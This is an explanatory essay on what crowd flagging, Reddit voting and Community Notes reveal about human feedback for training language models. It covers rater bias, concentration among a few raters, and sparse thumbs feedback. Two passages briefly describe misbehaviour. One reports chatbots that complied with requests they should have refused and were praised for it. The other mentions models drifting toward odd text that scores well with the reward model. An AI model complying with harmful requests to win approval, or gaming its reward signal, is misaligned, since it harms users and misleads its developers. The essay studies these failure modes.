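# What crowd flagging, voting and Community Notes teach about human feedback for AI

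## What are crowd flagging systems, and how does human feedback reach a language model?

Crowd flagging systems let an online platform collect judgements about content from its users. They include the report button beside a post, the arrows for voting a post up or down, and newer schemes such as Community Notes, in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write explanatory notes on posts and rate one another's notes. Platforms rely on their users partly because no staff could look at everything. When *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) described users as "a volunteer corps of regulators", YouTube was already receiving more than 100 hours of video a minute.

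Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also collect judgements from large numbers of people and use them to change how the models behave. Crowd judgements on platforms have a long public record of going wrong, which may help predict what goes wrong with feedback for AI. How much it helps depends on what each system does with the judgements of its raters (anyone whose flag, vote, rating or comparison counts).

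### Flags, upvotes and note ratings

A flag is a user's report that a piece of content breaks a platform's rules. To submit one, the user opens a menu and picks a reason. Reddit offers a single choice among 14 categories, while X asks a series of questions (Shim and Jhaver, 2024, *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*). The flag then triggers a review. Reddit described its process in a filing with the state of California covering the first half of 2024. Automated tools help prioritize the reports, the company decides whether the content broke its policy, and penalties range from a warning to short suspensions to a permanent ban. The number of flags need not affect the decision. YouTube tells its users that if reviewers find no violation in a video, "no amount of reporting will change that".

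Reviewers learn very little from a flag about why the user sent it. Crawford and Gillespie call flags "a thin form of communication". On Vine, a now-closed short-video service, users could only press a report button, without giving a reason. Longer menus on other sites let users name a category of offence, but leave little room to say how serious it is or to dispute the rule, and no site offered a flag for something troubling that should stay up. Crawford and Gillespie's essay opens with a still of two men kissing in the British soap *EastEnders*. Several Facebook users flagged it as graphic sexual content, and Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public row. From the flags alone, a reviewer could not have known which users had sincerely misread the rule and which objected to gay couples.

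A missing flag is just as hard to interpret. Most people who see a piece of content never flag it, and the platform has only a count of views. Crawford and Gillespie list the possible reasons for not flagging: people approve, they don't care, they were offended but doubted that a report would achieve anything, or they were offended but still think the content should stay up.

Users also flag for reasons unrelated to the rules, including political disagreement and personal vendettas. In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) cite earlier research on online gamers who reported teammates they blamed for a defeat. Their own interviews with 25 people who had recently flagged something found a more civic motive, the expectation that shared spaces will stay clean if everyone reports bad content. The researchers deliberately favoured volunteers from marginalised groups, so the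 interviews cannot show how common each motive is among users in general.

A more detailed flagging form might recover some of the missing information. Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 Americans flag inappropriate posts through one of 54 randomly assigned designs. People who could explain their flag in a text box felt they had more of a voice, and people who saw the community guidelines found the process more transparent. These findings are flaggers' impressions, so they don't show whether the extra text helps reviewers make better decisions.

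Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives some idea of how often user reports lead to action. In the second half of 2025, Snapchat users filed 22.1 million reports inside the app, and the company took 6.9 million enforcement actions in response, or about 31 for every 100 reports. The rate was about 51 per 100 for sexual content and 14 for harassment and bullying. For false information it was below one, with 5,202 actions from 795,267 reports. Several people may report the same item, so these figures don't show that more than 99% of those reports were mistaken. But the gap between categories is so wide that users who flag "false information" probably often mean something closer to "I dispute this".

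An upvote doesn't start a review. On Reddit, each logged-in user can vote once on a post, up or down, and the post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes (*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, 2016). The site can then list posts and comments by score, so the votes determine what later visitors see first. Reddit doesn't ask voters whether they meant "true", "funny" or "I agree". Flags can also work like votes. On Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, a flag is effectively a downvote, and enough flags push a story's score below zero (Raykar, 2026). A complaint that a story breaks the rules therefore affects its ranking in the same way as a low opinion of it.

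Community Notes contributors rate a note proposed for a post as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, according to *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the system's original name. A bridging algorithm, which rewards approval from raters who usually disagree, then uses the ratings to give the note one of three statuses: "Currently Rated Helpful", "Currently Rated Not Helpful" or, when the ratings show no consensus, "Needs More Ratings". X shows a note widely only if it is "Currently Rated Helpful". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs about 10 ratings to reach that status.

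Meta has built its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, as updated in September 2026, raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", with optional reasons, and a contributor must submit 10 ratings before any of them count. Ordinary users can like or dislike a published note, but this doesn't affect whether it stays up.

### From a comparison to a trained model

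Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge body of writing. This teaches it to continue a passage plausibly, which is a different skill from answering a question well. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve its answers.

The process starts with a person who reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Each such record is a preference pair, and a large collection of them makes up the preference data. People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer uses the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

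P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. If the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and P is one half. If A scores one point higher, P is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, P is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made.

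Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also puts all raters on one scale. Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters strongly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, or that all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks A 60% of the time. The reward model will learn the same gap in both cases, about 0.41 points, so its scores don't show whether the crowd was divided or hesitant. Unlike a bridging algorithm, the plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't keep track of who disagrees with whom.

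In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model can end up producing strange text that scores well but that no person would want. Some methods skip the reward model and fit the language model directly to the preference pairs, using the same formula.

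Four channels carry most of the human judgement that matters for the comparison with platforms:

- Paid comparisons are the classic source of preference pairs. A company hires people, gives them instructions and assigns them answers to compare.
- Thumbs clicks come from ordinary users, who mark a single answer as good or bad while using a chatbot. They are explicit feedback, meaning a deliberate signal, and developers have trained models on them.
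- Leaderboard votes come from public sites such as Chatbot Arena, where, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. The votes produce a public ranking of models, and the conversations can also serve as research or training data.
- Public input processes are organised consultations that ask members of the public how AI models should behave. Their results reach a model indirectly, once a developer has turned them into written principles.

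People also give feedback in their messages, for example by telling a chatbot that it has misunderstood. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that in longer ones, more than half of the later user messages contained such feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read these prompts, they found users congratulating the model for going along with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded whatever users praised would therefore reward some of these harmful responses.

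Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward. A language model can compare answers against written principles, a method Anthropic described in 2022. In mathematics and programming, software can often check a result against a known solution or run the code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on these checks to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, but still used reward models for open-ended requests, where no program can determine which answer is best.

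In practice, feedback can come from a mix of people and models. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find users' complaints in chat logs and a stronger model to write new answers that took the complaints into account. Training on those answers helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

In a working example from 2026, Miller and colleagues run an AI note writer for Community Notes that drafts up to three notes with each of two language models, one of which had extra training on Community Notes data. A small model trained to predict contributors' ratings then picks the best draft from each, much as a reward model would, and human contributors' ratings still decide whether X shows the note. In both projects, a limited number of human reactions guides a much larger amount of machine work. Developers publish too little about their training to estimate the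 human share of feedback across the industry, but it is hard to see what other than human reactions could ultimately set the target for tone, helpfulness and taste.

### Why crowds work, and when they fail

The argument for asking many people goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each rater picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and that the raters err independently, meaning one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As more raters are added, the share who pick the better answer tends to get closer to 60%, so it is less likely to fall below half. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 raters and about 98% with 101. With 1,001, it is wrong less than once in a billion comparisons.

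Now suppose the raters share a bias, and 60% of them prefer the worse answer because it is longer and sounds more confident. By the same arithmetic, the majority of 101 raters is now wrong about 98% of the time. Adding more raters makes the majority even more likely to be wrong.

Most real collections of ratings presumably lie somewhere between these cases. Suppose the bias operates in one comparison out of five, and each rater has the usual 60% chance of being right in the other four. Each rater is then right 56% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 raters is right in only about 79% of comparisons, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%. If the raters' errors were independent, the same 56% accuracy would make a majority of 101 right about 89% of the time, and a majority of a thousand almost always right. How far to trust a crowd therefore depends more on whether its members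 make mistakes on the same items than on their average accuracy.

Raters may not judge independently because they have the same tastes, because they coordinate, or because the system pushes them toward the same answer. Crawford and Gillespie describe an example of the last in the game *League of Legends*, whose Tribunal let experienced players judge reports of bad behaviour. Players earned points for "correct" verdicts, which meant voting with the majority, and those who kept voting against it gradually lost access. Players had good reason to guess how others would vote, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with nothing to gain from it.

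### Where the comparison stops

When someone flags a post, a reviewer can consult a written rule to decide whether the post broke it. People asked for a preference instead choose the better of two answers. Both answers may be good or both poor, and two careful people may choose differently because they want different things. A 60–40 split over a flag suggests that somebody has misread the rule or the post, but the same split over two poems may involve no error. The jury arithmetic applies only where one answer really is better.

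Flaggers also select themselves, and a platform can't tell what the majority who don't flag think. Paid raters must answer every comparison they are assigned, so a company knows what each of them chose, although the raters may differ from the people who will use the model. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are more like flags, since most users never click.

The largest difference is how far one judgement reaches. A flag normally concerns one post or account, and a person can overrule it. For example, YouTube kept up the heavily flagged video of Neda, a woman shot by Iranian military police during the 2009 protests, because its staff judged that the video's news value outweighed the rule on violence. A reward model generalises from its ratings to answers that nobody has rated. This can reduce the effect of individual raters' random mistakes, but it can also spread a bias that raters share.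 If raters favoured confident answers to history questions, the reward model may also favour confident answers about medicine, even if no rater compared any medical answers. The language model is then trained repeatedly on the reward model's scores, so even a slight bias in the ratings can become a consistent pattern in its answers.

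## Who takes part, and how much does a small active group decide?

Who chooses to take part can bias the ratings. On social media, estimates of how many people report content depend heavily on how the survey question is asked. *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2023 survey of 1,067 UK adults. Of these, 86% knew that they could report content to a platform, and about 60% of those who knew had done so at least once, or roughly half of all respondents. In Germany, 34% of the public have reported something to a platform at least once, according to earlier survey data cited by Quint et al. (2026).

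Rates are much lower when people are asked about a particular encounter with harmful content. Bright and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in which 20% of the adults who had come across something harmful reported it, flagged it or marked it as junk. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* puts the figure at 11% among 11- to 17-year-olds who had recently seen harmful content, while 15% pressed a dislike button.

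The gap between 20% and 60% may arise because the two surveys measured different things. This is a simpler explanation than the one Bright and colleagues suggest, that behaviour may be changing quickly. Ofcom asks people how they responded to the most recent potential harm they encountered (*Online Nation 2024 Report*, 2024). Someone who reports one in five harmful items has a 59% chance of having reported at least one after encountering four, so both figures could describe the same population. The lower figure is the relevant one for judging what can be learned about content from flags.

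People also report some harms more readily than others. Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025) found that 38% of UK children who had come across hate speech reported it to the platform, compared with 35% of those contacted by a stranger and 23% of those who had seen false or misleading information. A platform that compared these problems by counting flags would underestimate false information relative to hate speech.

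Platforms rarely disclose how many different people file reports. One exception is the social network Bluesky, which received 9.97 million reports from 1.24 million users in 2025, or about eight each (Bluesky, 2026). Those users made up about 3% of its user base, though that base presumably includes many dormant accounts.

### Who the reporters are

In Bright and colleagues' survey, people who had seen or received harmful content were much more likely to have used the reporting tool. Women's odds of having reported something were 38% higher than men's, after adjusting for exposure and worry about online harm. Right-leaning users also reported more, although the researchers had predicted that the left would make more use of safety tools.

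Quint et al. found nearly the opposite profile in Germany. They surveyed 699 people who had sent potentially illegal content to REspect!, an independent reporting service whose reports platforms must prioritise under EU law, and compared them with a sample of 1,353 people chosen to approximate the German public. Of those who had reported content, 54% were men, 39% were women, and 45% had at least a bachelor's degree. Half had attended a protest in the past year. The group's political views clustered far to the left of the comparison sample's.

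The two results don't necessarily conflict. An independent service that campaigns against online hate probably attracts different people from a reporting menu beside a post. Also, only 5–11% of REspect!'s users agreed to take the survey in a given month, so the most committed may be overrepresented. Together, the studies suggest that different reporting channels attract different groups of people, and that a platform can't assume these groups share the politics of its users overall. The studies don't support the idea that flaggers lean the same way everywhere.

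The German reporters mostly had public-spirited reasons. When asked why they report content in general, 35% named civic duty and relatively few named personal experience. Of the content they reported, 39% targeted groups they didn't belong to and 18% attacked them personally. These motives don't make the reporters representative, and a small number of frequent reporters, whose politics were more uniform than those of the rest, sent in a disproportionate share of the reports.

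### Ten raters and 4,587 notes

Researchers can study concentration much more closely on Community Notes, because X publishes the ratings and the code that turns them into decisions. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed the full record from January 2021 to December 2025, which contains about 184 million ratings from about 1.3 million raters. Raters gave about 140 ratings each on average, but the most active 20% gave about 80% of the total.

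The researchers summarise this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is the average gap between two randomly chosen raters, divided by twice the overall average:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the number of ratings from rater i, and n is the number of raters. G is 0 if everyone rates equally often and approaches 1 if one person does all the rating. For Community Notes it is 0.78, so two raters picked at random differ by about 220 ratings on average. In Nudo and colleagues' yearly figures, G rises from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then is 0.79 in both 2024 and 2025. Concentration therefore looks more like a stable feature than a worsening trend, although they write in their conclusion that activity has become increasingly concentrated as the program has grown.

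Active raters also return to posts by the same authors. The researchers measured this using a subset of notes on posts by accounts that earlier work had labelled Republican or Democratic. The subset covers 18.2 million ratings, about 10% of the total. From a fitted curve, they estimate that a person who has given 1,000 ratings has judged notes on posts by about 340 different authors. The number would be about 590 if raters had picked posts without regard to author.

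The same subset gave them a measure of political leaning. Approving a note that calls a Democrat's post misleading counts as a signal against Democrats, and rejecting it counts as a signal in their favour. Each rater's score runs from −1 (every signal favours Democrats or opposes Republicans) to +1 (the reverse). The average across raters with at least 30 ratings was −0.08, close to balance, but raters formed two clusters in every group for which they report Ashman's D, the distance between two clusters divided by their typical width. The clusters were furthest apart among the most active raters, with a D of 4.2 in the top tenth, compared with 2.7 to 2.9 in the four least active tenths. The top tenth also leaned Republican.

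This evidence for polarization is weakened because the leaning score comes from the ratings themselves. A careful rater who rated every note honestly would still get a partisan score if most of the misleading posts they happened to see came from one party. Some of the difference between active and inactive raters may also be statistical, because a score based on 30 ratings is noisier than one based on 3,000, and noise makes clusters wider.

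In the study's main experiment, which doesn't depend on the leaning score, Nudo and colleagues deleted every rating by the 10 most active raters and recomputed the status of the notes with X's published code. They repeated this for the top 100 raters and so on up to the top 10,000. X normally locks a note's status after 14 days, so they removed the locks to let old notes change. With only the top 10 raters removed, 4,587 (3%) of the 152,565 notes that had been visible to all X users lost that status. Another 7,768 notes lost the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful".

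Removing 10,000 raters had a larger effect, especially on the notes rated not helpful. The overlap between the old and new lists of these notes (the number on both lists divided by the number on either) fell to 69%. Those 10,000 people are about 0.77% of the 1.3 million raters, or one in 130, not about 0.007% as Nudo and colleagues write. The 10 most active raters are about 0.0008%.

Ten people can affect thousands of published notes without deciding those notes alone. A note that scores just above the publication threshold can lose its place when a few ratings disappear, whoever gave them. Nudo and colleagues deleted only the busiest raters' ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how many notes would have changed if the same number of ratings had been removed at random. It also doesn't show that the 4,587 notes were bad. They may have been good notes that were published only because these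 volunteers kept rating.

The simulation also holds everybody else's behaviour fixed. If the top 10 raters left, others might rate more, or X might show notes to different people, and some of the lost notes would probably be published after all. The researchers also could not reproduce every detail of X's live system. The result is best read as showing that a noticeable share of what Community Notes publishes currently depends on a handful of people continuing to rate. Nudo and colleagues suggest that X could cap each person's activity or give hyperactive raters less weight.

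### Do unpublished writers give up?

Note writing is similarly concentrated. Since 2024, the top 1% of note writers have written 36% of all notes rated helpful, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), whose data now run to June 2026. About 40,000 people write a note in a typical month, compared with 605,000 who write or rate one.

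Many note authors stop contributing within a year. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the share still contributing after six months fell from 63% of authors who joined in early 2023 to 44% of those who joined in late 2024.

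Discouragement may be one reason contributors stop writing notes. Only about 10% of notes are published, and Truong and colleagues and Nudo and colleagues both state that contributors whose notes go unpublished are less likely to continue. But that pattern alone can't show that rejection drives people away, because someone who writes careless notes may rarely get published and may also have had little interest in continuing.

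Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. The algorithm publishes a note only if its helpfulness score is above 0.4. The researchers compared newcomers whose first note ended up slightly above this threshold with newcomers whose first note ended up slightly below it. Luck largely determines which side such notes fall on, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The analysis adjusts for notes that were public for a while before their scores dropped.

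Having a first note published appeared to raise the chance of a second by 9.6 percentage points, from a base of about 69%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5 points. A simpler regression gave about 3 points, which was also not statistically significant. The effect could plausibly be moderate or zero. The method also tests only the first note, so it can't detect whether somebody who writes 20 notes and never sees one published becomes discouraged.

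For a short period in May 2025, X accidentally displayed no notes, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Some of those who continued may not have noticed the outage. Having their notes seen probably matters to many authors but isn't their only reason for writing. The study followed only authors, so it is unknown whether visibility also matters to raters, who do most of the work and get no byline.

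### The chatbot users who never click

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots depend on volunteers too, and very few people press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from an internal coding assistant at Google, covering 372 professionals who used it regularly (more than 10 requests each). They sent about 36,000 messages and rated the assistant's answer about 200 times, a rate of 0.6%. Only 2% of the 6,300 conversations contained a rating.

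Dislikes were rarer still on a large Chinese AI assistant. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in a sample of 40,000 dialogue sessions, or 0.16%. This rate leaves out likes, and it is per session, so it should be compared with Google's 2% of conversations, not the 0.6% of messages. If the sampled sessions were about five exchanges long, like the dialogues in the finished benchmark, users disliked only about one answer in 3,000. The users had volunteered their logs for research, so they may not be typical.

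Users who gave no feedback clearly weren't always satisfied. In the same 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one, which they treat as signs of dissatisfaction. Some of these users may have changed their minds. Even so, a developer who looked only at dislikes would miss nearly all the problems. Nam and colleagues found emotional reactions in about 8% of user messages, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one.

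Sparse feedback would be a minor problem if clicks were a random sample. A service with a billion answers a day could learn plenty from 0.1% of them. The trouble is selection bias: some satisfied people are far more likely to leave a trace than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this for signals such as copying an answer. They write the observed signal as a product:

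Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is the sort of person who acts in that situation and 0 if not. A copy appears in the log (Y = 1) only when both are 1. The log looks the same (Y = 0) whether the user was dissatisfied or was satisfied but passive.

Suppose that 80% of users are happy with a chatbot's factual answers and 80% are happy with its casual conversation. People copy facts into documents, so 30% of users who are happy with a factual answer copy it, while only 2% of those happy with a conversational reply do. The logged copying rates are then 24% and 1.6%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as a failure would predict that factual answers are 15 times as likely to satisfy people, even though users liked both equally.

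To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues estimate two probabilities for each answer, the chance that the user was satisfied and the chance that a user would act, and weight the training data accordingly. They prove that this removes the bias if the estimates are right. The estimates are hard to get right because clicks alone can't separate the two probabilities. A copying rate of 1.6% fits 80% satisfaction with a 2% tendency to act just as well as it fits 2% satisfaction with an 80% tendency to act. The researchers tested their method on existing preference datasets in which they simulated the missing feedback, so they knew the true preferences and controlled how the feedback went missing. Real users may give no feedback for reasons that the simulation didn't include.

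A thumbs-down is more informative than a user not copying an answer, because it definitely shows that the user was displeased. But it still leaves out the majority of users, who give no feedback. If annoyed experts click and annoyed beginners just leave, the data will over-represent the experts' complaints no matter how many clicks the company collects.

### The people behind preference data

Paid comparisons avoid this kind of self-selection, but the group making them can be very small. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, it had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. When several contractors judged the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the group did not represent everyone who would use its models.

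Volunteer projects attract more people, though not necessarily a broader mix. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant, an open dataset released in 2023, but survey respondents were 89% male, with a median age of 26. Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three each on average. Its organisers expected those users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. For the 2024 PRISM dataset, researchers instead recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds alongside their ratings, which makes it possible to check whose preferences a model has learned.

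The number of raters doesn't fully show how many people shape a model. Ordinary reward-model training weights every comparison equally, so someone who supplies 100 times as many comparisons has roughly 100 times the influence. Suppose 100 people contribute and, as on Community Notes, 20 of them supply 80% of the judgements, with the work split equally among those 20 and among the other 80. Individual quirks then average out only as well as with about 31 equally active raters. With 40 contractors and the same imbalance, the equivalent number is about 12.

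A developer could repeat Nudo and colleagues' experiment on its own data by deleting the comparisons made by the 10 most active raters, retraining the reward model and counting how many of its rankings change. Outsiders usually can't, because companies seldom publish their commercial preference data or say how much of it each rater supplied.

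## Do raters judge the content or the side it comes from?

A small, self-selected group of raters would do less harm if they judged every item on its merits. It is hard to tell from a platform's records whether they do, because posts attacking one party always differ in other ways from posts attacking the other. Experiments avoid this problem by keeping the wording fixed and changing only whom a post attacks or who seems to have written it.

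### Five experiments with a flag button

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025), in *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, ran five preregistered experiments, committing to their analysis before collecting data. American participants read part of a news story and then comments made to look like replies to it. Twenty-four comments were abusive, including calls for violence and comparisons to vermin, and 24 were mildly critical, such as a complaint that a party focuses on the wrong issues. The researchers asked participants to click a flag icon beside any comment that they found offensive and would normally report.

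In Study 1, 161 Democrats and 155 Republicans saw comments attacking one of the two parties, chosen at random. They flagged 47.1% of the abuse and 1.3% of the criticism. They flagged 50.5% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 43.8% of the abuse aimed at the other. Nearly all of this gap came from Republicans, who flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats flagged 46.1% of the abuse aimed at Democrats and 45.6% of the abuse aimed at Republicans.

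The other studies repeated the method with different disputes. The abortion studies used misogynistic abuse of women who supported or opposed abortion rights.

| Dispute | Participants | Flag rate for abuse of own side / other side | Flag rate for criticism of own side / other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats and Republicans | 316 | 50.5% / 43.8% | 2.0% / 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 316 | 55.3% / 49.4% | 2.8% / 0.4% |
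| Climate change | 320 | 56.5% / 48.6% | 4.6% / 0.5% |
| Abortion | 319 | 65.4% / 53.7% | 5.0% / 0.7% |
| Abortion, with both sides attacked in one feed | 310 | 60.4% / 56.6% | 4.5% / 2.5% |

A comment's severity affected flagging far more than which side it targeted. Flag rates for abuse and criticism differed by 46 to 56 percentage points, while flag rates for abuse of the rater's own side and abuse of the other side differed by 4 to 12. But these comments were either extreme abuse or mild criticism. Moderators' hard cases fall between the two, where raters have more room to favour their own side, so severity probably matters less in everyday flagging.

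The bias recurred in every dispute, but the Republican pattern from Study 1 did not hold for conservatives in general. In the vaccination, climate and first abortion studies, the main analysis found no significant difference in bias between the two camps. In the last study, supporters of abortion rights favoured their own side when flagging abuse (63.1% against 56.8%), and opponents did so when flagging criticism (6.9% against 3.4%).

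The side a comment attacked made the largest relative difference when the comment probably didn't deserve a flag. Participants in the climate study were about nine times as likely to flag mild criticism of their own side as mild criticism of the other. This could matter a great deal on a real platform, where criticism is presumably much more common than abuse. Suppose that 5 of every 100 hostile comments are abusive and the other 95 are only critical. At the climate study's rates, a rater would flag about 7.2 of every 100 comments attacking their own side and 2.9 of every 100 attacking the other. At the mixed feed's rates, the figures would be 7.3 and 5.2, still a much wider gap than for abuse alone.

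The mixed feed also cut the gap for abuse from 11.7 points to 3.8. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both groups under attack reminds people that the other side suffers too. Participants who saw both kinds of comment could also have guessed the study's purpose and tried to look consistent.

### When only the author changes

Feezell, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *Who Gets Flagged?*, varied the apparent author of a post instead of its target. In July 2021, 2,500 members of a US survey panel saw four short feeds, each with one inflammatory post and two decoys, and marked any posts they would report for breaking community standards. The researchers wrote the inflammatory posts to be offensive but within the usual rules. One called for terrorists to be tortured, and another described all police officers as racist. Each inflammatory post appeared under the name and photograph of a Black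 man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman, or with no such identification.

None of the four identities produced a statistically detectable change in reporting. Participants were also no more lenient toward authors who shared their race or gender. Democrats reported all four posts more often than Republicans did, but this is a difference in strictness, since a strict rater flags more posts regardless of who wrote them.

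The null result makes a large effect unlikely in this setting but doesn't rule out a small one. Participants may also have paid little attention to the photographs. When the researchers tested the photographs on 37 other people, they usually identified race and gender correctly, but the researchers had asked them to look for these traits.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Enock and colleagues showed raters comments attacking a group they belonged to, while Feezell and colleagues indicated the author's race and gender with a name and picture beside posts about other subjects. People may protect their own group from attack without penalising authors from other groups. Neither team tested whether Republicans are quicker to flag a post when they know a Democrat wrote it.

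Coscia and Rossi (2020), in *Distortions of political bias in crowdsourced misinformation flagging*, used a simulation to study how a source's politics affects flagging. They wanted to explain a pattern in Facebook data on widely shared Italian links. Nine of the ten most reported sites were major newspapers or news sites, and the tenth was satirical, yet fact-checkers had found the reported news stories to be true. Coscia and Rossi propose that readers flag accurate stories from sources whose politics differ from their own.

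In their model, readers and news sources have political positions between −1 and 1. After some rearrangement, the formula for how unacceptable a reader finds an article is:

U = d / (d + t)

Here d is the distance between the reader's position and the source's, and t is the article's truthfulness, from 0 to 1. The reader flags the article if U exceeds a threshold, say 0.3. A reader at 0.8 flags a completely true article from a centrist source, because U = 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. The same reader doesn't flag a mostly false article from a source that is also at 0.8, because U = 0. When Coscia and Rossi ran the model with about 16,000 simulated users, most flags fell on neutral, truthful sources, because moderate readers shared their articles widely and some reached readers at the extremes.

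Enock and colleagues cite Coscia and Rossi's work as evidence of how people behave, but it included no experiment on people. Its formula already assumes that readers never flag a source that shares their exact political position, however false its articles are. The model fits the Facebook data better than a version without politics, but large outlets could also collect more flags because more people read them. The curve fitted to the real data implies that a site with ten times the traffic received only about 1.6 times as many flags, so the big newspapers received fewer flags relative to their traffic than smaller sites did. Coscia and Rossi offer a plausible mechanism, but the evidence that real users flag true statements from opponents has to come from elsewhere.

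### Party lines in Community Notes

In *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022) found that users of Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, were more likely to judge a post misleading or a note unhelpful if its writer was from the other party. The users' politics predicted these judgements far better than the content of the posts and notes did.

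People who choose targets by party can still judge them correctly. According to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers worked, professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the posts that Birdwatch users had called misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the users on 86% of them. Agreement from a single checker is a lenient standard, and the review didn't cover misleading posts that users had ignored because they came from their own side. Still, Birdwatch users seem to have usually been right about the posts they called misleading, even though party influenced which posts they chose to check.

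Crowds can do well when researchers choose the items and the raters. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people read only the headlines and opening sentences of articles. Their combined judgements matched those of fact-checkers who had researched the full articles. Selecting people who were more liberal, more deliberative or more knowledgeable about politics improved the match only slightly. Individual leanings therefore did little harm when the groups were balanced and raters could not choose what to rate.

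Making political identities visible may also cause problems. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which 432 people each wrote a note about a political post and then revised it with a partner. Some pairs chatted under nicknames such as "Democrat 1", while others had neutral nicknames. The researchers measured the benefit of working together as the joint note's helpfulness rating minus the average rating of the two individual notes.

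Joint notes were more helpful overall, but the benefit was significantly smaller when partners knew each other's party. Some of these pairs wrote slightly worse notes together than they did individually. Democratic raters, Republican raters and a panel of three PhD students from outside the US all gave the same verdict. The party labels affected how well people wrote together, but the experiment didn't test whether raters mark down a note when they can see its author's party. Contributors on X normally can't see this, because they write under aliases.

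### Why do more Republican posts get notes?

Community Notes labels Republican posts as misleading much more often than Democratic ones. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% of these notes were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 notes that reached helpful status, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Notes on Republican posts were also more likely to reach that status (10.4%) than notes on Democratic posts (6.8%).

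In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after the Republican share grew under Elon Musk's ownership.

Renault and colleagues also reject bias among contributors as the cause. If overrepresented Democrats were proposing too many notes on Republican posts, the bridging algorithm should filter out the partisan notes and lower the Republican share. Instead, that share rises from 60% of proposed notes to 70% of the notes that pass the algorithm.

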